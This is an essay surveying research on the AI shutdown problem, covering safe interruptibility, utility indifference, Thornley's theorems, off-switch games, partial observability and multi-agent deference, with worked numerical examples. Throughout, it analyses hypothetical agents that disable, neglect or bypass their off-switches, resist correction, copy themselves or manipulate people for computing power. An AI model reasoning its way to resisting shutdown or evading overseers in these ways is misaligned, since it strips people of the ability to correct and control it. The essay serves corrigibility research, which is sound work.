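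Orseau and Armstrong say that safe interruptibility is needed during learning because agents keep adapting to a changing environment, but their proofs assume that the environment's rules are fixed. If the rules change, Q-learning's target still leaves out forced actions, so pressing the button gives the agent no new reason to avoid it. But the proofs no longer guarantee that the agent will behave well. They require the learning rate to shrink over time, which can make the agent slow to adapt. If the rate is 1/n, where n is the number of visits to a place, and the rewards there change after 10,000 visits, another 1,000 visits move the agent's estimate only 9 per cent of the way to the new value.

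An agent that ignores interruptions when learning also loses the information they carry. Suppose a bridge on the robot's route has become unsafe, and an operator stops the robot each time it approaches. A safely interruptible robot learns nothing from this and heads for the bridge again the next day, because it acts as though no one will interrupt it again. It is safe only while the operator keeps watching and the stop order keeps arriving. An agent that learned to avoid the places where people stop it would be safer near the bridge, though in the warehouse the same habit would keep it indoors.

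The protection also covers only interruptions that go through the built-in mechanism. If the staff lose the remote control and start unplugging the robot instead, Q-learning treats the lost reward as an effect of the environment and learns to avoid it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that interruptions can also change the joint policy that a server learns for a group of agents. Stopping one robot changes what its partners experience, and they may have no signal that it was interrupted.

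An agent that never expects an interruption also doesn't prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that someone stops every night at 2 a.m. It should put down its load beforehand, and they suspect that this requires a completely different solution. Of the five conditions for a working stop, their method helps with the fifth, that the system does not prevent the stop, but not with the fourth, that the state it stops in is safe.

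### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Utility indifference deals with permanent shutdown by paying the agent for what it loses. Stuart Armstrong proposed such compensatory rewards, and Nate Soares and colleagues developed the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015). At the moment of shutdown, the agent receives

compensation = expected value if it carries on − expected value if it is switched off

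For the agent in the opening example, this is 100 − 0. Its expected value with a working switch becomes

V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.95 × V + 0.05 × 100)

and the solution is V = 100. Without the switch, V is also 100. Disabling the switch for a cost of 1 would leave the agent with 99, so it is not worth any cost. Nor does the agent gain by causing its own shutdown.

By the same reasoning, the agent will not maintain the switch. Suppose the contacts are corroding and the switch will fail unless the agent cleans them. Cleaning them would lower its expected value from 100 to 99.99, so it lets the switch fail. When building a successor, the agent will leave out the switch if including one would lower its expected value at all. It will even break a working switch for a trivial gain. For example, an indifferent drone would drop its emergency receiver if it could fly slightly further without the weight.

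*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists four criteria that Soares and colleagues set for a correctable agent: it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, it tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system evolves. Indifference provides only the tolerance in the first criterion. That might be enough in a fixed environment, because the designers could install a good switch once. But switches wear out, and a software update can disconnect them, so whether the agent still has a working switch after a long period depends on the last two criteria.

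The compensation also has to change when the environment does. Suppose the designers fix it at 100 and the agent's earnings then rise to 2 per step. Carrying on without a switch is now worth 200, but with the switch the agent expects only about 117, so it would again give up as much as 83 to disable the switch. If its earnings instead fall to 0.5 per step, carrying on is worth 50 while a shutdown still yields 100, so the agent gains by provoking one. Calculating the compensation from the agent's own current estimates avoids both problems. Those estimates may be wrong, but the same error affects both the compensation and the agent's estimate of what carrying on is worth, so it cancels out.

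### Thornley's three theorems

The calculations so far assume an agent that adds up numerical rewards. Thornley's theorems apply to a wider class of agents, described only by which outcomes they prefer. His agent faces a choice of three actions:

- Leave: people keep control of the button, and the agent thinks it will be pressed with probability g.
- Prevent: the agent interferes, and the probability falls to f.
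- Cause: the agent interferes the other way, and the probability rises to h.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers it to be pressed will choose Cause. Each prefers a higher chance of its better outcome, however small the difference. An agent that wants to stay on will choose Prevent even if this only cuts the chance of a press from 5 to 4 per cent.

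The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have one preference or the other. An agent could avoid both if it were exactly indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, but any small improvement or setback would give it a preference, and changing conditions constantly bring improvements and setbacks. Suppose a drone's software is indifferent between shutting down now and delivering 100 more parcels. If it prefers 101 parcels to 100, as a useful delivery agent should, it must prefer delivering 101 parcels to shutting down.

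The third theorem shows that agents patient enough to be useful will give up reward now to influence the button later, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up. In the numerical example, someone will certainly shut the agent down in 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, preventing this is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 100, or about 37, today. With a factor of 0.9, it is worth less than 0.0003. Making an agent impatient would therefore keep its switch safe, but the agent would also ignore any task that takes 100 steps to produce a reward.

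Each theorem depends on conditions, and any agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of them. Thornley presents these conditions as places to look for a solution. One condition is that the agent cares only about the consequences of its actions, and not about whether it has tampered with the button.

Thorstad objects to the theorems at this point. His dog would generally rather eat what is in its mouth, but prefers to drop it once he asks. He argues that a request to shut down likewise changes an agent's situation. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that gives weight to human wishes will prefer complying with the request to ignoring it. *The Off-Switch Game* develops a design based on the first point, that the request is evidence, in which an agent unsure of its goal has a reason to keep its switch.

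This is a fair limit on what the first theorem shows. Thorstad considers whether an agent would resist a shutdown request when continuing would cause a catastrophe, and in that case an agent needs only a modest regard for people to comply. Ordinary stops are harder, because an agent may have good evidence that the operator is mistaken about a small matter, and the request then gives it little information. Thorstad also assumes that someone makes the request before the agent acts, whereas the third theorem is about an agent that interferes with its switch long before anyone asks it to stop.

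### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley's own proposal drops the condition that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. People often can't do this either. For example, someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after a law firm offers an extra $100. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can remain when one option improves slightly.

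In a later essay, *The shutdown problem*, he suggests training agents to have such gaps between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times. The agent would still have preferences between courses with the same shutdown time, so it could prefer delivering 20 parcels in an hour to delivering 10. A second principle, Timestep Dominance, keeps it from accepting a loss just to change when shutdown happens. Roughly, the agent rejects an option if another is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for some.

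Suppose a drone's operator will switch it off after either one hour or two, with equal probability. If the drone leaves its off-switch alone, it delivers 10 parcels in one hour or 20 in two. If it interferes, it loses the time needed to deliver one parcel but makes the two-hour shift 99 per cent likely.

| Choice | Parcels if shut down after 1 hour | Parcels if shut down after 2 hours | Chance of the longer shift | Expected parcels |
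|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Interfere | 9 | 19 | 99% | 18.9 |

An agent that maximises expected parcels interferes. An agent that follows Timestep Dominance compares the columns one at a time, finds that interfering is worse in both, and leaves the button alone. It doesn't need an accurate estimate of when the shutdown will come, which helps if conditions change. But the rule forbids interfering only if doing so loses the agent some parcels.

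The usual objection is that incomplete preferences tend to become complete, because gaps in them let an agent trade its way to an outcome it considers worse. Suppose the drone has a one-hour shift with 10 parcels. If someone offers it a two-hour shift with 20 parcels instead, it may accept because it has no preference between the two. For the same reason, it may then trade that shift for a one-hour shift with 9 parcels, which it considers worse than the shift it started with. An agent that can change its own decision rules might prevent this by filling the gap with a preference for longer shifts, which would bring back the incentive to avoid shutdown.

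Thornley replies that the agent can prevent such losses without a complete ranking if it never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. The drone gave up the shift with 10 parcels, so under this rule it must refuse the one with 9, and the gap in its preferences between one-hour and two-hour shifts remains.

The reply rebuts the claim that the gaps have to close, but it is less reassuring about behaviour over a long series of choices. After refusing the 9 parcels, the drone keeps the two-hour shift, just as it would if it preferred longer shifts. The more options it has turned down, the more often its past refusals will determine its choice. The rule also relies on memory, so a restart that clears the drone's record of past offers would remove the protection.

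To train such agents, Thornley proposes giving them a lower reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who tried this in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to lengthen the game. They measured the agent's neutrality between the possible lengths l as

−Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and about 0.47 if it chooses one 90 per cent of the time. The trained agents came close to the best possible score and collected nearly as many coins as they could for whichever length they chose.

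Thorstad objects that this measure leaves out a loss. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 10 in a long one, a neutral agent chooses between them at random and averages 5.5 coins, whereas an ordinary agent collects 10. The loss has no upper limit, because the neutral agent keeps choosing at random however many coins the long game offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. How much the loss matters depends on how often the agent can affect its own running time. A drone whose operator fixes its hours loses little. But if the designers count a flat battery as a shutdown, the drone has no reason to recharge, so they have to define "shutdown" narrowly enough to exclude the ordinary ways that work ends.

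### Ranking the stop above every task

A designer could instead give the agent a bonus for obeying. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows why no fixed bonus is large enough. If each parcel is worth 10 and obeying an order to stop is worth 50, a drone with four parcels left gives up 40 by stopping, so it obeys. With six left, it would give up 60, so it ignores the order. A larger bonus only raises the number of parcels at which the drone disobeys. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the drone could no longer tell a good delivery from a bad one.

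Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic ranking. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the person's instruction about shutdown. It considers how well they do the task only to break ties. No number of parcels can outweigh an order to stop, and when there is no order, the agent works normally. Complying also includes staying on when nobody has asked for a shutdown, so the agent has no reason to cause a shutdown itself.

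An agent might fail to learn this ranking from examples. If the training data do not record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the agent learns whichever response was more common. If people wanted the agent to carry on in 95 per cent of the examples, it would learn to prefer carrying on, even in the other 5 per cent. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building in the top rank by hand and letting the agent learn only its preferences about tasks. They leave how to do this in a real system to future work.

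Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a longer ranking, in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. The second rank supplies what utility indifference lacks, since the agent will now give up some task reward to keep a corroding switch working. Nayebi can use finite weights because the design limits the reward from tasks. If that reward can never exceed 100, a weight just above 100 for obeying is enough in a simple case. The limit has to be part of the design, because if engineers had only observed that an agent's reward never exceeded 100, a change that doubled the reward could put tasks above obedience. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can alter the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever break the rules.

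A strict ranking makes the agent stop regardless of K, the harm done by stopping, so only the person who gives the order can weigh that harm against the danger of continuing. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's autopilot, which is safe to switch off because a qualified pilot is there to take over. That assumption can become false without any change to the agent. If an airline removed the second pilot and the remaining one fell ill, an autopilot that ranked obedience first would still disconnect when told to. Nayebi's limit on side effects should reduce the damage an agent leaves behind, but the aircraft would still have no one fit to fly it.

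Strict rankings also work badly when probabilities are small. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider an order to shut down easier to handle because it is clear. That is true once the order has arrived, but if the top rank also covered orders that might arrive later, the agent could spend all its time checking its radio, because avoiding even a one-in-a-billion chance of missing an order would rank above any delivery.

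### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second. An agent too weak to reach its off-switch does the work, while a dangerously capable one reaches the switch and turns itself off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens at a set pressure. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) similarly propose making shutdown the agent's only goal and removing the barriers to it once the agent has completed its tasks. They argue that shutdown is easier to define than most goals and gives an agent less reason to gather resources.

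Conitzer's design puts the agent inside two sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and an off-switch lies just outside it. Any dangerous ability should be enough for the agent to open the inner sandbox. For example, unrestricted web access would be dangerous, so the designers set up a web page that opens the inner sandbox as soon as the agent visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can also let the agent open it by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating a real person.

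Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for this to prevent anyone from ever building a dangerous agent:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is already enough to leave the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an agent between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
3. That agent leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger agents.

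If all four hold, the conclusion follows, because an agent on the way to the dangerous level would have shut itself down and ended the programme. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and offers them mainly to show how much could go wrong. The third fails if the agent first copies itself or reshapes the world to make sure that it stays off. An agent that can't reach the button might also misbehave to make people switch it off, as one would expect from Thornley's first theorem. The fourth depends on the developers, who may respond to losing a valuable system by restarting it with a stronger inner sandbox. If they do this often enough, the agent will already be dangerous by the time it can break out and shut itself down.

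The proposal assumes that a shutdown is harmless, which may be true at first but not once people rely on the system. Conitzer imagines an agent that works for years, until society depends on it, and then finds a way to shut itself down. People could go back to an earlier, less capable version. But if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, made the shutdown possible, earlier versions may be able to use it too. The backup would then fail for the same reason as the original, as Ariane 5's second inertial unit did. Conitzer's partial remedy is to use puzzles that an agent either solves at once or never solves, which makes a late shutdown less likely.

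### Situations the agent has never met

All these designs depend on an agent keeping the preferences its designers gave it. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) argues that training may not determine what an agent prefers in new situations, even if the agent accepted every shutdown during training.

Krakovna and Kramar start from the fact that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. The agent would have scored the same whether it learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals that fit the training behaviour the training-compatible set. Any reward for states the agent did not visit in training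 is compatible with that behaviour.

Suppose the agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state whose reward it collects once, while carrying on can lead to other states that it can revisit indefinitely. Two goals that are equally consistent with the agent's training can lead to different choices here. The first goal gives the shutdown state a reward of 10 and one of the revisitable states a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, visiting that second state at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the agent shuts down. The second goal swaps the two rewards, so shutting down is worth 1, carrying on is worth 50, and the agent carries on.

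Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has n different partners that favour carrying on, one for each state that the agent can revisit, so at least n out of every n + 1 goals avoid shutdown. That is 75 per cent with three such states and 99 per cent with 99. The swap doesn't work in reverse, because a high reward that the agent can collect only once may still be worth less than a low one it can collect many times.

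Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Every compatible goal is equally likely.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get back from the new state to any state it knew in training.

Whether the last one holds depends on how one describes a state. It doesn't hold for a drone that meets a new headwind on its way to a familiar base. But if the description includes the date, every state after the end of training is new and no earlier one is reachable, even if nothing important has changed. The theorem would then apply to an agent on its first ordinary day of work, which suggests that the result depends mostly on the assumption that goals are equally likely.

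Thorstad rejects that assumption. It implies that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is as likely as not to steal an albino one, because it has never seen an albino snake. He argues that present systems generalise much better than this because they learn what theft is and recognise it in new settings. An agent that has obeyed many shutdown requests should likewise recognise a new one.

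Thorstad is right that the fraction n/(n + 1) counts goals and is a poor estimate of how an actual agent will behave. But his argument assumes that the new request resembles the old ones in the features the agent has learned to respond to. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" looked the same until someone moved the coin. If every shutdown in training came as a typed message at the end of a finished task, the agent may have learned to stop when its work is done rather than when it is asked, and the difference would first appear when someone asked it to stop halfway through a task.

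## Making an agent defer because it is unsure what people want

An agent with a fixed goal gains nothing from an order to stop, but an agent that is unsure what people want can learn from it, because the person giving the order may know that the agent is about to do something harmful. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell built a small mathematical model of this idea in their 2017 paper *The Off-Switch Game*.

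### The game and its theorem

The game has two players, a person and a robot, and one possible action. The action is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person. It moves first and has three choices:

- Act: the robot bypasses the person, for example by disabling its off-switch, and carries out the action.
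- Switch off: the robot turns itself off and the action does not happen.
- Defer: the robot announces the action and waits, and the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

Both players receive U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and uses the switch when U is negative. To the robot, acting is therefore worth E[U], switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth

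E[max(U, 0)]

where E is the average over the robot's probabilities. The theorem states that deferring is never worse than either alternative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, deferring is strictly better.

Suppose a drone is about to leave a parcel in a customer's garden, and the customer can press a button that makes the drone land and switch off. The drone assigns a probability of 0.6 that the customer would want this delivery. The delivery is worth +10 if the customer would want it and −10 if not.

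Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more because the customer blocks the unwanted deliveries. A switch that shut drones down at random would not help. If lightning shut down half the waiting drones, waiting would be worth only 1, because lightning would stop wanted and unwanted deliveries equally often.

### Russell's case for uncertainty

Russell has argued for building AI systems this way more generally, including in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" sums up why a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stay on. People can't write down everything they care about, so any objective engineers fix in advance will leave something out. A machine that treats such an objective as complete will resist correction in the cases where it needs correcting. A machine is right to be unsure about its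 objective, and that doubt gives it a reason to accept correction.

The design also avoids a weakness of utility indifference. An indifferent agent lets a corroding switch fail, but the drone in the example would give up anything worth less than 4 to keep its switch working. The drone also has no reason to switch itself off, because doing so is worth 0.

A robot that is too unsure of what people want becomes less useful. Nalisnick points out in the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem* that a robot that always sees some chance of harm will ask about everything, and so no longer automates anything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had four or eight possible actions than when it had one.

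### People who make mistakes

The theorem assumes a person who always chooses correctly. Suppose instead that the customer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the delivery is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so the drone defers only if e is below 0.4. If the drone becomes 95 per cent sure that the customer wants the delivery, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it defers only if e is below 0.05. In this example, a drone that would otherwise act defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

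Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors accept this consequence. They say a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off-switch. They also prove that a robot that is certain about U has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

In practice, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper therefore gives the probability that the person allows an action as

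1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 5, the person is wrong about 12 per cent of the time when U is +10 or −10, but 45 per cent of the time when it is +1 or −1. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when it defers:

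|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

If μ = 2 and β = 5, the limit is 10 when σ = 10, so the robot defers, but only 1.6 when σ = 4, so the robot acts on its own. Because σ is squared, halving the robot's uncertainty lowers the limit as much as making the person four times as erratic.

### Three changes of situation

A drone that defers when it leaves the factory may stop deferring later, even though nobody has changed its goal or its switch. The table starts with a drone that is 60 per cent sure and a customer who errs 10 per cent of the time, then changes one thing in each row.

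| Situation | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 |
| Customer has too little time and errs 45% of the time | 2 | 1.5 |
| Drone is 95% sure | 9 | 8.5 |
| Switching off costs 20 | 2 | −0.2 |

In the second row, events now move too fast for the customer to judge. A defender of the design can reply that the drone now has a reason to slow down, though this works only if there is still time to ask earlier. If asking earlier brought the error rate back to 10 per cent, deferring would again be worth 3 more than acting, so the drone would accept a delay that lowered the payoff by less than 3.

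In the third row, the drone has learned more about the customer. If its 95 per cent confidence is justified, the customer is better off, on average, when the drone decides. But suppose it learned this over a dry summer, and in autumn the customer wants parcels left in the garden only 60 per cent of the time. The drone then gets 2 by acting, when it would get 5 by deferring. It will keep ignoring the button until it updates its estimate.

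In the last row, a crowd has gathered under the drone, so an emergency landing is now worth −20. A perfectly rational customer would never press the button, because even an unwanted delivery is worth −10. Deferring to such a customer is worth 2, the same as acting, and any chance e of a mistaken press lowers that to 2 − 22e. More uncertainty about the delivery would not restore the incentive to defer unless the drone assigned some probability to the delivery being worse than −20. The practical remedy is to find a less harmful way to stop.

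The calculation also leaves out the delay and annoyance of asking. If these reduce the value of deferring by 3.5 per request, deferring in the original situation is worth only 1.5, and the drone acts without asking.

### Learning without asking

In the original game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors call this an important limitation. A robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

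Suppose an update lets the drone read the customer's messages, which reveal for certain whether the customer wants the delivery. If reading them lowers the drone's payoff by 0.5, it gets 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 by reading them and deciding alone, compared with 5 for deferring to a customer who errs 10 per cent of the time. The drone gains by disabling the switch first, because the customer might still press it by mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on a robot's sources of information as well as on how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

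Critics call the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned all it can from a person, including from the order to stop, it has no further reason to obey. One reply, from work by Milli and colleagues that *The Veto Variable* cites, is that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order literally. This is a good reason not to want blind obedience in general, but it is less convincing for an off-switch, which people need most when the robot has misunderstood their preferences.

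Two other designs aim to keep the robot deferring as it learns. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* requires an agent's preferences about shutdown to be independent of its preferences about tasks, so greater confidence about a delivery would not weaken an order to stop. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and includes the original as a special case. At each step the agent either acts alone or asks. Its incentive to ask comes from rewards that it learns rather than from doubt about what the person wants, so it could keep asking after that doubt is gone. But the paper describes the learned policy as dependent on context, so a change of context could make the agent ask too rarely.

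### Doubt about the wrong things

A robot can be unsure what people want and still leave their actual wishes out of the possibilities it considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how this can make an off-switch fail. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader theory behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals from what the person does.

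Carey's robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth

2 − 52θ

Here θ is a fact about the person's preferences that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and recommends an option. But in 1 robot out of 10, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. That robot calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. It is still unsure about θ, but both values are higher than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the person recommends.

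A faulty robot and a θ of 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time, and each time the loss is 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

Carey then adds an off-switch in three ways:

1. The robot decides for itself whether to obey. The faulty robot ignores the order to shut down, for the same reason that it ignored the recommendation.
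2. The programmers hard-code the robot to obey. The person can now recommend the safe option and shut down any robot that takes the risky one. This earns 1 from the working robots and 0 from the faulty ones, an average of 0.9.
3. The hard-coded robot can also reach the risky outcome by a route on which the switch doesn't work. The faulty robot takes that route, and the average is negative again.

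Carey chose the numbers to make his point. If only 1 robot in 100 had the error, the person could achieve an average of about 1.2 even without a working switch. But the person still couldn't stop the faulty robots, which are the ones an off-switch is meant for.

A change in the environment can have the same effect without any programming error. Suppose the drone's designers allowed for customers who dislike noise or late deliveries, but not for children in the garden. When a customer sees children below and presses the button, the drone's model contains no good reason for the order, so the best explanation under the model is that the customer has made a mistake.

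One reply is to test the robot's model before relying on it. Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot should obey every order for a trial period and, if its model then predicts those orders badly, keep obeying permanently. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. The person always orders the good action, but the robot records both under one name, so its predictions seem perfect and it passes the trial. Afterwards it carries out the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, nobody can shut the robot down by ordering it to. A software update could create this fault in a working robot by changing what a command does while keeping its name.

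Another reply is to include every possible preference in the model from the start. Carey objects that no computer could reason about all of them, so engineers would have to use approximations, which can also contain errors. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. The robot should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it. Carey thinks this could be possible within the CIRL framework, so he doesn't object to using uncertainty, only to relying on it alone.

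*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that can rewrite its own reward. Suppose its ordinary rewards never exceed 10, rewriting makes every later reward greater than 20, and being off yields 0. An agent that maximises the reward it receives then prefers rewriting to being off, however unsure it is about the state of the world. Russell's robot would have no reason to rewrite its reward, because it values what the person wants and changing a stored number doesn't change that. But developers often train agents with numerical rewards, so they would need some assurance that training had produced an agent like Russell's.

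### When the robot and the person know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

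| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs the old code immediately and asks only about the new code. The person then knows that a request means new code, and agrees only on version 2.0. The four results are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75. On these numbers, even a perfectly rational person is better off with an assistant that sometimes bypasses the switch.

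Garber and colleagues prove that if either the person or the assistant knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without any loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. They show this with an example that has two types of code and three equally likely versions of an operating system. The first type of code is worth +1, −2 and +3 on versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and the second is worth −5, +3 and +3.

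If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for the person to agree only on version 2.0. This plan is worth 1 on average. If the person can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run the first type of code without asking and to ask about the second, which the person refuses only on version 1.0. The average then rises to 4/3. The extra information lets them run the code in every case except the one worth −5, but only if the person can tell from the assistant's request which code it has.

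An obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the person what it knows, and if it can pass on everything, it can always defer without loss. Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues built games in which adding a single possible message changes the best plan from always asking to almost never asking. An assistant that works faster than anyone can read its reports can pass on only part of what it knows.

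These plans also depend on both sides knowing the payoffs. Suppose an update to version 2.0 makes the old code delete the wrong files, so that running it there has a payoff of −20 instead of −1. An assistant that follows the earlier plan still runs the old code without asking, and the average payoff falls from 1.75 to −3. The person gets no chance to object, even if they know about the update.

The best plan by definition gives the person the highest payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that it still matters if the agent avoids the switch, because the payoff may not include everything the person cares about. They don't claim that their examples are typical, and they leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

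### Agents that defer alone but not together

Agrawal and colleagues show that two agents may each defer when working alone but not when working together. In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign and can launch it, wait for the marketing manager's decision or scrap it. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of the budget and the second gets 60 per cent, so their combined value is

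0.4 × U₁ + 0.6 × U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the values of running each campaign alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The manager knows the true values but sometimes makes mistakes (β = 1). In each cell of the table, the first number is what agent 1 expects and the second is what agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
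|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Without the other campaign, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). But if both wait, the manager might run only the other agent's campaign, which each agent expects to lose money. Agent 1 can prevent this by launching, which raises its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41. Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03), and agent 1 still does better by launching (−0.10) than by waiting (−0.18). Both agents therefore bypass the manager, although each would expect a better result if both waited.

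This can't happen if the combined value is U₁ + U₂. Agent 2's decision then adds the same amount to each of agent 1's three choices, so agent 1's best choice stays the same. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of agents. But even a small interaction between the agents' actions can change the best choice. Suppose σ and β are both 1, so that agent 1 defers up to an expected value of 0.5, and it expects its action to be worth 0.4. If a change in the market makes the two actions worth an extra 0.15 together, agent 1's action is worth 0.55 when agent 2 acts, and agent 1 no longer defers.

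In the advertising example, the individual agents preferred waiting by only about 0.01, so a small change was enough to reverse that preference. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with several other ways of combining values. Their definition of failure includes cases where an agent would rather switch itself off than wait, which is less dangerous than bypassing the person. They also assume that the agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate. Communication might help the agents agree to wait, though they could also mislead each other.

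A designer could test the agents as a group or reward them for waiting together. Either approach would have to cover the combinations of agents that interact in practice, including those with agents that another company adds later.

### What human control requires

The off-switch game makes obedience depend on the robot's estimate of how much an order is worth. Carey and Everitt instead start from what the person needs to stay in control. Their three conditions are that the robot obeys a shutdown order (obedience), that a shutdown does no harm on average (caution), and that the person orders a stop whenever one is needed (vigilance). Unlike the off-switch game, their model does not assume that the person is rational or follows any particular pattern of mistakes.

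The three changes to the drone's situation can each undermine one of these conditions. If events become too fast to judge, the customer may not be vigilant. They can still be vigilant by pressing the button whenever in doubt, but this causes more needless stops. If the drone becomes confident enough to ignore the button, it is no longer obedient. If switching off carries a penalty of 20, the drone is not cautious.

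An agent has to obey any order the person might give, not only the orders the person does give. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version of this requirement, in which the agent must only never ignore an actual order. An agent could satisfy the weaker version by making sure that nobody ever asks it to stop. To test the stronger version, someone has to deliberately order a shutdown, including in situations where people would normally let the agent continue.

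Even an agent that meets all three conditions might manipulate people about other things. Carey and Everitt imagine one that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the harm, a vigilant person has no reason to shut it down.

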